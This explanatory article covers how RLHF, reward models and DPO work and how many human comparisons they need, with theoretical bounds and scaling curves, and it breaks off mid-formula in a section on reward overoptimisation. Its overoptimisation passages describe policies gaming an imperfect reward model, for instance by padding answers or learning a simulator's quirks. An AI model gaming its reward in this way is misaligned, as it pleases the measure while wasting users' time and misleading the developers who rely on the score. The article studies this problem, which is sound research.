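# Sample efficiency and reuse of feedback data in aligning large language models

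## How language models are trained on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers is better. Researchers call each such judgement a comparison or a preference label. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers now use it alongside other methods in post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant.

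Comparisons cost time and money. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for the same judgement from an AI model. Researchers therefore want to get more out of fewer human comparisons. Some methods choose which comparisons to pay for or keep, and others reuse existing labels and responses. Each method changes some step of the same basic procedure.

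### From a choice to a score

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a well-known version of that procedure, which they used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first hired contractors to write good responses to sample prompts and trained the model to imitate those responses. They used human comparisons of model responses only after this step.

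For example, a developer gives a model the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". The model writes two responses, with some randomness in the choice of words so that they differ. Response A explains that sunlight mixes many colours and that air scatters the blue part most. Response B explains the same physics in terms of the fourth power of the wavelength. An annotator reads both and picks A, and the developer stores the prompt, the two responses and the choice. The record doesn't show how much better A was, or whether either response was any good, since an annotator can pick a wrong answer over a worse one.

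The developer then trains a reward model on many such records. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. To connect rewards to choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers A to B as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

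where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same answer, because only the gap matters. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%.

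Labels are noisy under this formula. At a score gap of 1, the worse response still wins about 27 comparisons in 100, so any single label may be wrong. Some labels also carry much less information than others. If the reward model already correctly scores two responses three points apart, the annotator will choose the higher-scored one about 19 times in 20.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $w$ marks the preferred response, $l$ marks the rejected one, and the difference $r_w - r_l$ is called the margin. If the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the model more than an expected one. The formula also places every response on a single scale, so it cannot represent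 an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Training the policy under a KL penalty

A trained reward model can score responses that no labeller has read. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank responses to about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and then trained the language model on about 31,000 prompts without human labels. In this second stage, the language model is called the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response. The policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable.

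Left alone, this process drifts towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

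Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the reference model gives each of them half the time, A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and $\beta$ is 1. A policy that matches the reference model has an average reward of 0.5 and no KL penalty. A policy that always gives A has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.69, for a net of 0.31. The best policy gives A about 73% of the time, with an average reward of 0.73 and a penalty of 0.11, for a net of 0.62. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy gives A more than 99.9% of the time.

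Some papers use "KL penalty" to mean a different penalty. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) pull the policy towards a moving average of its own recent versions. This limits how much the policy changes at each step, but the average moves as training goes on.

### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the penalised problem above. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

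$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the factor cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from stored comparisons:

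$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction measures how much more probable training has made a response than it was under the reference model. The logarithm of that fraction, times $\beta$, acts as the response's reward. The loss subtracts the rejected response's reward from the preferred one's, converts the gap into a Bradley-Terry probability, and takes the negative logarithm, averaged over the dataset. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every gap is 0 and every loss is 0.69. If the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the gap at $\beta = 0.1$ is only 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. A gap of 1 would require the ratio between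 the two probabilities to grow about 22,000-fold. Small changes in the probability of each word can produce growth that large because they multiply across the hundreds of words in a response.

Each update pushes up the probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a larger push when the current policy ranks the pair wrongly. However, the loss can improve even if the preferred response becomes less probable. If its probability halves while the rejected response's falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the ratio between them grows and the loss falls. The lost probability goes to other responses, including ones that appear in no comparison. Lambert calls this preference displacement and notes that its practical effect is not well understood.

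### When the labels arrive

Asghari and colleagues distinguish three schedules for collecting feedback. In offline collection, the starting model writes all the responses and annotators label them before training begins. In periodic collection, the developer stops at intervals, trains a new policy on all the feedback gathered so far, and uses it to write the next round of responses. In online collection, the reward model and the policy both change after every small batch of labels, which covers 64 prompts in their experiments.

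Researchers define "online" differently. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call a method online if the policy keeps generating new responses during training, even when the reward model scoring them comes from a fixed set of comparisons. One round of the InstructGPT procedure is online by this definition but offline by that of Asghari and colleagues, which depends on when the labels arrive.

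With human annotators, the schedule partly depends on logistics. Lambert describes a typical contract with a labelling company as six weeks of weekly deliveries, which suits periodic collection well enough. Updating a model after every 64 choices requires annotators who respond while training is paused.

### Whose responses they are

On-policy data are responses generated by the current policy. Off-policy data come from another model or from an earlier version of the same one. Strictly, a response becomes off-policy after a single training step. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the same family of models.

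The distinction matters because the average reward of another policy's responses estimates how well that policy performs, not the current one. Consider again a prompt with two possible responses, where A now has reward 0 and B has reward 1. The old policy gave A 80% of the time and B 20%. The current policy gives each half the time, so its true average reward is 0.5. Ten stored responses from the old policy will typically include eight As and two Bs, with an average reward of 0.2.

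The standard correction is to multiply each response's contribution by an importance weight, which is the current policy's probability of the response divided by the old policy's. The weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for B. Eight As then count as five responses and two Bs also count as five, so the weighted average is 0.5, the correct value.

The correction becomes less reliable as the policies move apart. If the old policy had given B only once in a hundred times, B's weight would be 50. About nine in ten batches would contain no B and yield an estimate of 0, and most of the rest would contain one B and yield an estimate of 5. The estimates would still average to the right value over many batches, even though almost every individual estimate would be wrong. PPO reduces this problem by clipping, which stops a response from contributing to the update once its weight has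 moved outside a narrow band around 1 (say 0.8 to 1.2) in the direction the reward favours. Implementations usually clip each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. According to Lambert, it is common to take one to four update steps per batch before the policy generates new responses.

Coverage uses the same ratio to describe how well the labelled responses represent those the trained policy will produce. Song and colleagues define it by the maximum, over all responses, of the policy's probability divided by the data's probability. If that maximum is small, any response the policy is likely to write is also reasonably likely to appear in the data. If the policy can produce a response that the data could never contain, the ratio is infinite and no reweighting helps. Global coverage requires the ratio to be bounded for every possible policy, while local coverage requires this only for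 policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

Estimating the KL penalty requires fresh samples from the current policy, because the KL divergence is an average over that policy's responses. DPO uses only stored responses, so its loss does not measure how likely the policy has become to produce other responses. When the comparisons come from someone else's dataset, the model that generated the responses may not be available to serve as the reference. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute reference model to imitate the preferred responses in the dataset.

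### Four budgets

"Needs less data" can mean fewer labels, fewer responses for annotators to read, fewer generated responses, or less training compute. Reducing one of these often increases another.

Ranking several responses at once yields more comparisons for the same amount of reading. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine implies 36 pairwise comparisons, whereas judging 36 separate pairs would mean reading 72 responses. However, the 36 comparisons are not independent evidence. When the researchers shuffled such comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they grouped all the comparisons from each prompt together. Counting the comparisons derived from rankings therefore overstates how much the annotators contributed.

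Methods that pick informative pairs usually reduce the number of labels needed by generating more responses. The online method of Asghari and colleagues generates 16 responses to a prompt and sends two to the annotator, then generates 16 more for a prompt in a fresh batch when it updates the policy, for a total of 32 responses per label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collects a response from each of 30 different models before choosing two to compare. The paper compares this approach with simpler rules, one of which needs no judge because it pairs a large model with a small one and assumes that the large model's response is better.

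| Procedure | Responses generated for the query | Responses judged | Comparisons obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ranking (Ouyang and colleagues) | 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 6 to 36, correlated |
| Chosen pair, online (Asghari and colleagues) | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Chosen pair from 30 models (Melikidze and colleagues) | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Best and worst of 30 (a baseline in the same work) | 30 | 30 | 1 |
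| Large model against small model (a baseline in the same work) | 2 | 0 | 1, assumed |

Collecting feedback periodically saves labels but uses more compute. Shorter rounds keep the responses closer to the current policy, but each round trains a new reward model on all the data so far. With eight equal rounds, the reward models process 4.5 times as many comparisons as a single offline run would, and with sixteen rounds, 8.5 times as many. Whether any of these tradeoffs is worthwhile depends on the prices of labels and compute. Generating 30 responses to save a few labels is much easier to justify when a specialist charges ten dollars per prompt than when an AI judge costs a fraction of a cent.

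### Measuring a saving

Label efficiency is the number of comparisons a baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the number the new method needs. The choice of baseline can change this ratio severalfold. If a method reaches the target score after 5,000 comparisons, the same training with randomly chosen pairs reaches it after 10,000, and an offline pipeline reaches it after 40,000, then the method's label efficiency is 2 relative to random selection and 8 relative to the offline pipeline. Only the first ratio isolates the benefit of choosing pairs well. Asghari and colleagues report a more than tenfold saving relative to offline RLHF, so their figure includes the benefit of updating the policy online. The target score also matters, because if the baseline levels off just below it, the ratio has no finite value, however small the difference in quality.

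The score is most often a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's responses to those of a fixed baseline model. A win rate of 50% means parity. Ouyang and colleagues used human judges and chose a baseline near the middle of their range of models, since a very weak or very strong one would push every result towards 100% or 0%. Asghari and colleagues average a judge's preference probabilities over 1,000 prompts kept out of training instead of counting wins. If the judge gives the new model a 60% chance of being preferred on every prompt, averaging gives 60%, while counting wins gives 100%. Win rates from different papers are rarely comparable for this reason, and the judges may differ too.

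Most experiments on label efficiency use a simulated annotator, a model that supplies the comparisons in place of people. Asghari and colleagues use a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scores both responses, converts the difference between the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability, and draws the choice at random with that probability. They picked a simulator much larger than the models they were training so that its preferences would be hard to learn, as human preferences are. Melikidze and colleagues use a large language model as the judge instead of a reward model.

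Simulation costs little enough that researchers can repeat the same comparison of methods many times, which human labelling seldom allows. But an annotator that draws its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula makes the reward model's main assumption true by construction, and it leaves out the effects of fatigue and changing standards. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, reports high agreement between its simulated annotators and people, including a shared preference for long answers and lists, but also biases found only in the simulation. The training settings that worked best differed between simulated and human feedback, so a method tuned on one may perform worse when deployed with the other. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias.

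The remaining hazard is overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which true reward must fall as the proxy's score rises. Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, in which the reward model does badly on new comparisons. An overoptimised policy scores very well, but on an imperfect measure of quality. For example, a reward model may learn from its labels that longer answers tend to win. Early in training, longer answers may be more complete. Later the policy adds padding, and the score keeps rising even though the padding wastes readers' time. The KL penalty delays this by keeping the policy's responses similar to those the annotators saw.

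Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), studied overoptimisation without paying for huge numbers of human labels. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human annotators to label the comparisons that train a second, proxy reward model. They then trained a policy against the proxy and used the gold model's score to see when the two diverged. Experiments with simulated annotators can detect overoptimisation in the same way, but only relative to the simulator. If the same simulator supplies the labels and judges the win rate, the win rate includes any gains the policy made by learning the simulator's quirks.

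## Mathematical bounds on the number of comparisons needed

A proof applies to every problem that meets its assumptions, whereas an experiment measures label efficiency for one model, one set of prompts and one kind of annotator. A proof can also show that a method must fail on some of the problems it covers. Mathematicians get this generality by using simplified models of annotators and responses, and real language models violate several of the simplifications.

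### Dueling bandits and regret

Most of these proofs treat preference collection as a contextual dueling bandit. "Bandit" refers to slot machines, where a gambler must spend some money on poor machines to find out which one pays best. "Dueling" means the gambler sees only which of two machines did better, and "contextual" means the best machine depends on the situation. Here the situation is a prompt and the machines are the possible responses. In each round, the learner (the algorithm that gathers comparisons) picks two responses to a prompt, and an annotator chooses between them, usually according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

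Many proofs add an assumption about the rewards themselves. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, assume that

$$r(x,y)=\theta_1\phi_1(x,y)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(x,y)$$

where the features $\phi$ are $d$ known numbers that describe a prompt and response, and the weights $\theta$ are unknown. Estimating $d$ weights then gives the reward of every possible response. One way to get such features is to remove the last layer of a pretrained language model and use the numbers that would have entered it.

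Regret adds up how far the learner falls short of the best response over $T$ rounds:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_{y} r(x_t,y)-r(x_t,y_t)\Big]$$

If the best response always has reward 2 and the learner gives responses worth 1, 1.5 and 2, its regret after three rounds is 1.5. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$ means the learner is not improving. If regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall per round shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

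Sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed for the learned policy to be, with high probability, within error $\varepsilon$ of the best one. If the shortfall after $T$ comparisons scales as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the sample complexity scales as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Published bounds mostly omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they describe how the number of comparisons grows as a problem gets harder, but seldom how many labels a developer should buy.

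### Random prompts can miss the one that matters

Developers usually draw the prompts for labelling at random from a large pool. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that this can leave a large error no matter how well the learner chooses the two responses to compare.

An example of their construction has 1,000 prompts and a budget of 100 comparisons. Each prompt has one good and one bad response, each described by two features. For 999 prompts, the good response's features exceed the bad one's by (1, 0). For the remaining prompt, the difference is (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights are (6.9, 12.0), so the good response scores 6.9 points higher on every prompt and annotators choose it 99.9% of the time.

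A hundred random draws miss the odd prompt about 90% of the time. If they miss it and every annotator picks the good response, the labels are evidence only that the first feature is valuable. The best-fitting weights of the permitted size are then (13.8, 0), which rank the responses correctly for 999 prompts but score the bad response 6.9 points higher on the odd one. Overall, this outcome occurs about 82% of the time.

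The result depends on Das and colleagues' choice to measure error on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the loss in reward is about 0.007. A developer who cares about typical quality would hardly notice the loss, but one worried about a rare and dangerous request would. The result also requires a budget far smaller than the pool, since otherwise the developer could label every prompt.

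Das and colleagues' algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), picks the prompt and pair of responses where its current estimate is most uncertain. If $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features, the uncertainty is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$, where the matrix $H$ accumulates the feature differences that annotators have already judged. The uncertainty is large when $z$ points in a direction with few labels. In the example, APO would reach the odd prompt within its first two comparisons, and one correct label from each kind of prompt would be enough to recover the true weights exactly.

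The proven guarantee is much weaker than that. It bounds the worst-prompt error by a quantity proportional to $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, where $\kappa$ is one divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward gap the permitted weights allow. In the example $\kappa$ is about a million, so the bound becomes informative only after at least a million comparisons, even though the problem has only 1,000 prompts. APO's advantage also depends on the odd prompt having features that distinguish it from the others, because otherwise no selection rule could single it out.

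### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Ji and colleagues' algorithm, active proximal policy optimisation (APPO), receives prompts at random and selects which comparisons to have labelled. For each prompt, it draws a baseline response at random and finds the response with the highest plausible advantage over it. If earlier labels already give a precise estimate of the difference between the two, the algorithm skips the comparison. Otherwise it requests a label and updates the policy.

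Ji and colleagues proved that their algorithm's regret stays below roughly $d^2/\Delta$ and the number of labels below roughly $d^2/\Delta^2$, no matter how many rounds it runs. Here $d$ is the number of features, and so the number of weights to learn, while the gap $\Delta$ is the smallest amount by which any inferior response to any prompt falls short of the best one. Labelling can stop because, once every estimated difference is accurate to within $\Delta$, the learner can no longer mistake an inferior response for the best. An earlier algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues had a label bound that also grew with the cube of the number of possible responses, which makes the bound impractical for text.

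The bound is still very large for a language model. A model with about 7 billion parameters typically has a final layer 4,096 numbers wide. If $d$ is 4,096 and the gap $\Delta$ is 0.1, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is about 1.7 billion, whereas the dataset on which Ji and colleagues tried a practical version of APPO has about 62,000 comparisons. The true gap is probably far smaller than 0.1, because two responses that differ by a comma can have almost the same reward. Setting APPO's threshold also requires knowing $\Delta$ in advance or trying several values. Ji and colleagues note that their analysis does not apply to the practical version, which is based on DPO and estimates uncertainty from the model's own predicted reward difference.

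### Optimism

A policy that learns only from responses it happens to write may never write the best one. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration and prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that it can fail even with a single prompt and two possible responses. If the reference model rarely writes the better response, online DPO has a fixed chance of remaining at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. Both values are realistic, because Li and Yan (2025) cite them in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* as the best settings for InstructGPT.

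The standard remedy in reinforcement learning theory is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable reward function that fits the data so far. Suppose the labels place response A's reward between 0.9 and 1.1, and response B's between −1 and 3. An optimistic learner tries B because its reward could be as high as 3. The learner then either gets a high reward or narrows the range for B.

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) builds this into DPO by adding one term to the loss:

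$$\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here each $\tilde y_i$ is a response that the reference model generated in an earlier round, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the term affects training. Minimising the term lowers the probability of those responses and raises that of others, while the ordinary DPO loss keeps the policy consistent with the labels. In every round the annotator compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference model.

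Xie and colleagues proved that XPO's error shrinks in proportion to $e^{2R}\sqrt{C/T}$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards and $C$ is the coverability. Coverability is the coverage of the best dataset anyone could have collected, so a poor reference model does not make it worse. In the two-response example, $C$ is at most 2, and XPO avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ that makes online DPO fail.

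This theorem allows nonlinear rewards, but it assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, that the set of trainable policies contains the best one, and that the training step finds the exact minimum of the loss. Gradient descent on a neural network is not guaranteed to find that minimum, and Xie and colleagues expect it to be harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks.

### Why lopsided comparisons are so expensive

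The factor $e^{2R}$ multiplies the error, so the number of comparisons grows as $e^{4R}$, which is about 485 million for a reward range of $R = 5$. Xie and colleagues considered exponential growth intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and pointed out that every earlier guarantee had it too.

The logistic curve that converts reward differences into win probabilities is nearly flat at its ends, so comparing responses with very different rewards gives little information about the exact size of the difference. Suppose two responses have rewards of 7 and 8, and each is compared with a poor response that has reward 0. The first wins 99.91% of the time and the second 99.97%. Separating those two rates by two standard errors takes about 15,000 comparisons for each response. If the annotator compares the two good responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are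 enough to separate that rate from 50% by two standard errors.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, removed the exponential dependence on the reward range $R$. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, divides training into intervals. In the first, the current policy's responses are compared with the reference model's. Each interval's resulting policy becomes the opponent in the next. This policy improves on its own opponent by at least a constant amount of reward, so about $R$ intervals are enough to produce an opponent close to the best policy. SE-POPO also applies optimism to the probability of beating the opponent instead of to the reward. When the opponent is nearly as good as the response it faces, a small error in that probability implies only a small error in reward.

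The resulting sample complexity is about $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$. The $R^7$ factor is still large, at about 78,000 for a range of 5, compared with 485 million. Chen and colleagues state their main theorem for preference probabilities that are linear in known features. This assumption fits awkwardly with Bradley-Terry, where the probabilities follow a logistic curve, but an appendix extends the result to more general classes. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that also measures regret in preferences to avoid the exponential.

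Li and Yan showed that some optimistic algorithms do suffer the exponential delay, so it is not just an artifact of loose proofs. The first algorithm they considered is VPO, by Cen and colleagues, which draws both responses from the current policy but measures uncertainty relative to a fixed calibration policy. Consider one prompt with three responses, worth 1, 0 and 0, and suppose that the calibration policy always gives the good one. If the first comparison is between the two bad responses, the data don't rule out that both are far better than the good one. The optimistic policy therefore favours them and keeps comparing them with each other, which reveals nothing about how either compares with the good response. With probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least 0.5 short of the best value for $\tfrac12 e^{R/\beta}$ rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds at $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

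Drawing one response from the reference model, as XPO does, creates a different problem. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference model almost always writes a terrible response. Two other responses are far better, and one of them scores 2 points higher than the other. Nearly every label records a win over the terrible response, so the learner cannot tell the two good ones apart. The delay again grows exponentially with the reward range, up to a limit set by how rarely the reference model writes a good response. However, the proven harm is small, an error of at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1 in 64.

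Li and Yan instead pair a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy and measure uncertainty relative to the latest policy. Regret then grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is almost $\sqrt{T}$ for the small values of $\beta$ that developers use, and it does not depend exponentially on any other quantity. But the proof covers only a problem with no prompts and a fixed list of responses, each with a separate reward. The bound grows at least as fast as the square of the list's length, so it is useless for text, where the list would contain every possible sequence of words.

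Both papers recommend comparing the current policy's responses with others of similar quality, though they arrive at this advice differently. Chen and colleagues tested part of it using iterative DPO with a reward model as the annotator. After three rounds, the policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both responses in each compared pair came from the latest policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model. The difference is in the predicted direction but small.

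### Optimal design

Statisticians have long studied how to choose measurements before taking them. After some pairs have been labelled, the plausible values of the weights $\theta$ form an ellipsoid. D-optimal design distributes labels across pairs to minimise the ellipsoid's volume. The related G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair's reward gap. Several methods for choosing preference data use one of these criteria.

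Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both criteria are designed for the wrong goal. A reward model only has to order two responses correctly, so only the sign of the gap between their rewards matters. Suppose one pair's gap plausibly lies between 1 and 5, and another's between −0.2 and 0.3. The first range is eight times as wide, but every value in it is positive, so it is more useful to label the second pair. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm scores each pair by half the width of its range minus the size of its estimated gap, then labels the pair with the highest score. Here the first pair scores −1 and the second scores 0.2, so the algorithm labels the second.

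The new rule needs far fewer labels than a G-optimal rule in a constructed case with $d$ pairs whose gaps are unrelated, all equal to 1 except for a single gap of $\varepsilon$. The G-optimal rule spreads its labels evenly and needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$, while the new rule needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 1,000 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 100,000 labels against 1,100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

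A second algorithm has a bound that adapts to the difficulty of the particular problem. The bound's leading term matches the theoretical minimum up to a factor that depends on the largest reward gap. This factor is about 1.2 when the gap is 2 and about 2,750 when it is 10, so the flat ends of the logistic curve affect this bound too. The proof also requires annotators to relabel all the chosen pairs at the end, because the confidence formula does not hold for pairs that the algorithm selected in response to earlier labels.

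Zhao and Jun's goal of getting every sign right is debatable, because it requires spending the most labels on near-ties, where choosing the wrong response loses the least reward. They reply that a measure based only on the best response, like that of Das and colleagues, does not count errors in the order of the other responses, which a reward model also has to score. It is not known which goal leads to a better policy, and Zhao and Jun list the link between reward-model accuracy and policy quality as an open question.

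### Assumptions that language models break

The table converts the main guarantees into numbers of comparisons, leaving out constants, logarithms and some smaller factors. All of the guarantees assume the Bradley-Terry model or focus on it, except the one from Ji and colleagues, which also allows other choice formulas.

| Work | Comparisons needed | Main assumptions beyond the choice model | What fails for language models |
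|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | $d^2\kappa/\varepsilon^2$ | Linear rewards, known features | Training changes the features |
| Ji and colleagues | $d^2/\Delta^2$ | Linear rewards, known features, known gap | The gap is unknown and close to zero |
| Xie and colleagues | $Ce^{4R}/\varepsilon^2$ | Best policy is trainable, exact minimisation | Training finds only an approximate minimum |
| Chen and colleagues | $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$ | Linear preference probabilities, known features | Probabilities are not linear in fixed features |
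| Li and Yan | $1/\varepsilon^{\beta+2}$, times powers of the number of responses | No prompts, a short list of responses | The list of responses is astronomically long |
| Zhao and Jun | Set by the gaps of the particular pairs | Linear scores, known features, no exact ties | Training changes the features, and ties occur |

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) assumes linear rewards, as is common in this literature. This assumption describes a reward model fairly well if the developer freezes the network and trains only its last layer, but developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features along with the weights. Das and colleagues extend their analysis to broader families of reward functions in an appendix. Getting a useful bound for a large neural network still requires showing that the network belongs to a simple enough family.

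An incorrect choice model is a more serious problem because extra labels do not fix it. If annotators disagree about what makes a good answer, or their preferences are cyclic, no set of rewards reproduces their choices, and the estimate is a compromise. Active selection may make the compromise worse because it concentrates labels on pairs that are uncertain under the faulty model.

### Counting requirements instead of comparisons

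These bounds all target a single reward function. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) ask how many objectives a learner must see before it satisfies others it has not seen. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs to reach low error with high probability. They call each objective a proxy and define it by a loss function, a distribution of situations and a threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one proxy might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in hazardous conditions. Better imitation cannot make up for too many collisions, because each proxy has its own threshold.

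Estimating the difference between a finished model's performance on the training proxies and on the whole population of proxies, to within $\varepsilon$, takes a number of fresh proxies proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, and no method can do better in general. A pass-or-fail certificate takes fewer proxies. Suppose losses are scaled from 0 to 1, and a developer wants 95% confidence of catching any model whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 5% of proxies. Testing 120 random proxies with 35 examples each is enough, provided the developer accepts the model only if it passes all of them.

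The guarantee requires only that proxies and examples are drawn independently and that losses have a known range. But it does not extend beyond the population from which the developer draws the proxies, which may not capture what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many proxies a model must be trained on before it satisfies unseen ones. They expect this to be hard to answer for neural networks, because the available bounds are often too loose to explain how such networks generalise even with a single objective.

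## Measured gains from adding more comparisons

A developer deciding whether to buy another 100,000 labels can learn more from measured data-scaling curves than from proven bounds, which are too loose for this decision. A data-scaling curve plots some measure of quality against the number of comparisons used in training. Most published curves flatten, so each further gain requires many more labels than the last. How soon they flatten depends on whether quality is measured as the reward model's accuracy or as the true reward of a policy trained against it.

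### Early curves for reward-model accuracy

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted an early curve at the AI company Anthropic. They trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices. Accuracy was how often a model gave the higher score to the response the crowdworker had picked. For comparisons about helpfulness, they found

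$$\text{accuracy in per cent}\;\approx\;72+1.5\ln\frac{D}{80{,}000}+0.7\ln\frac{P}{100\text{ billion}}$$

where $D$ is the number of comparisons and $P$ the number of parameters. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms, but it elsewhere gives log(64) as about 4.2, which is true only of the natural logarithm. Ten times more comparisons therefore add 1.5 × 2.30, or about 3.5 percentage points, and doubling them adds one point. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 80,000 takes 72,000 new labels, and the next 3.5 points take 720,000. Making the reward model ten times larger adds only 1.6 points.

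The formula roughly fits one kind of data. When Bai and colleagues trained on comparisons of summaries instead, the curves changed abruptly between model sizes and no simple formula described them. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' labels on only about 63% of a sample of pairs, so many of the remaining errors may be disagreements between people that more data would not remove. Accuracy also fell on pairs in which both responses scored highly, and a policy produces more of these as it improves.

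### What happens under optimisation

A reward model's accuracy on stored pairs doesn't show how reliable its scores remain when a developer trains a policy against it. Bai and colleagues tested that reliability by splitting their human data in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and scored it with the second. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model gave higher scores than the second. Both models learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, so the test could not detect errors that the two models shared.

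In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton could measure true reward directly, because a gold model with 6 billion parameters defined it. They let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and fitted two formulas for the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

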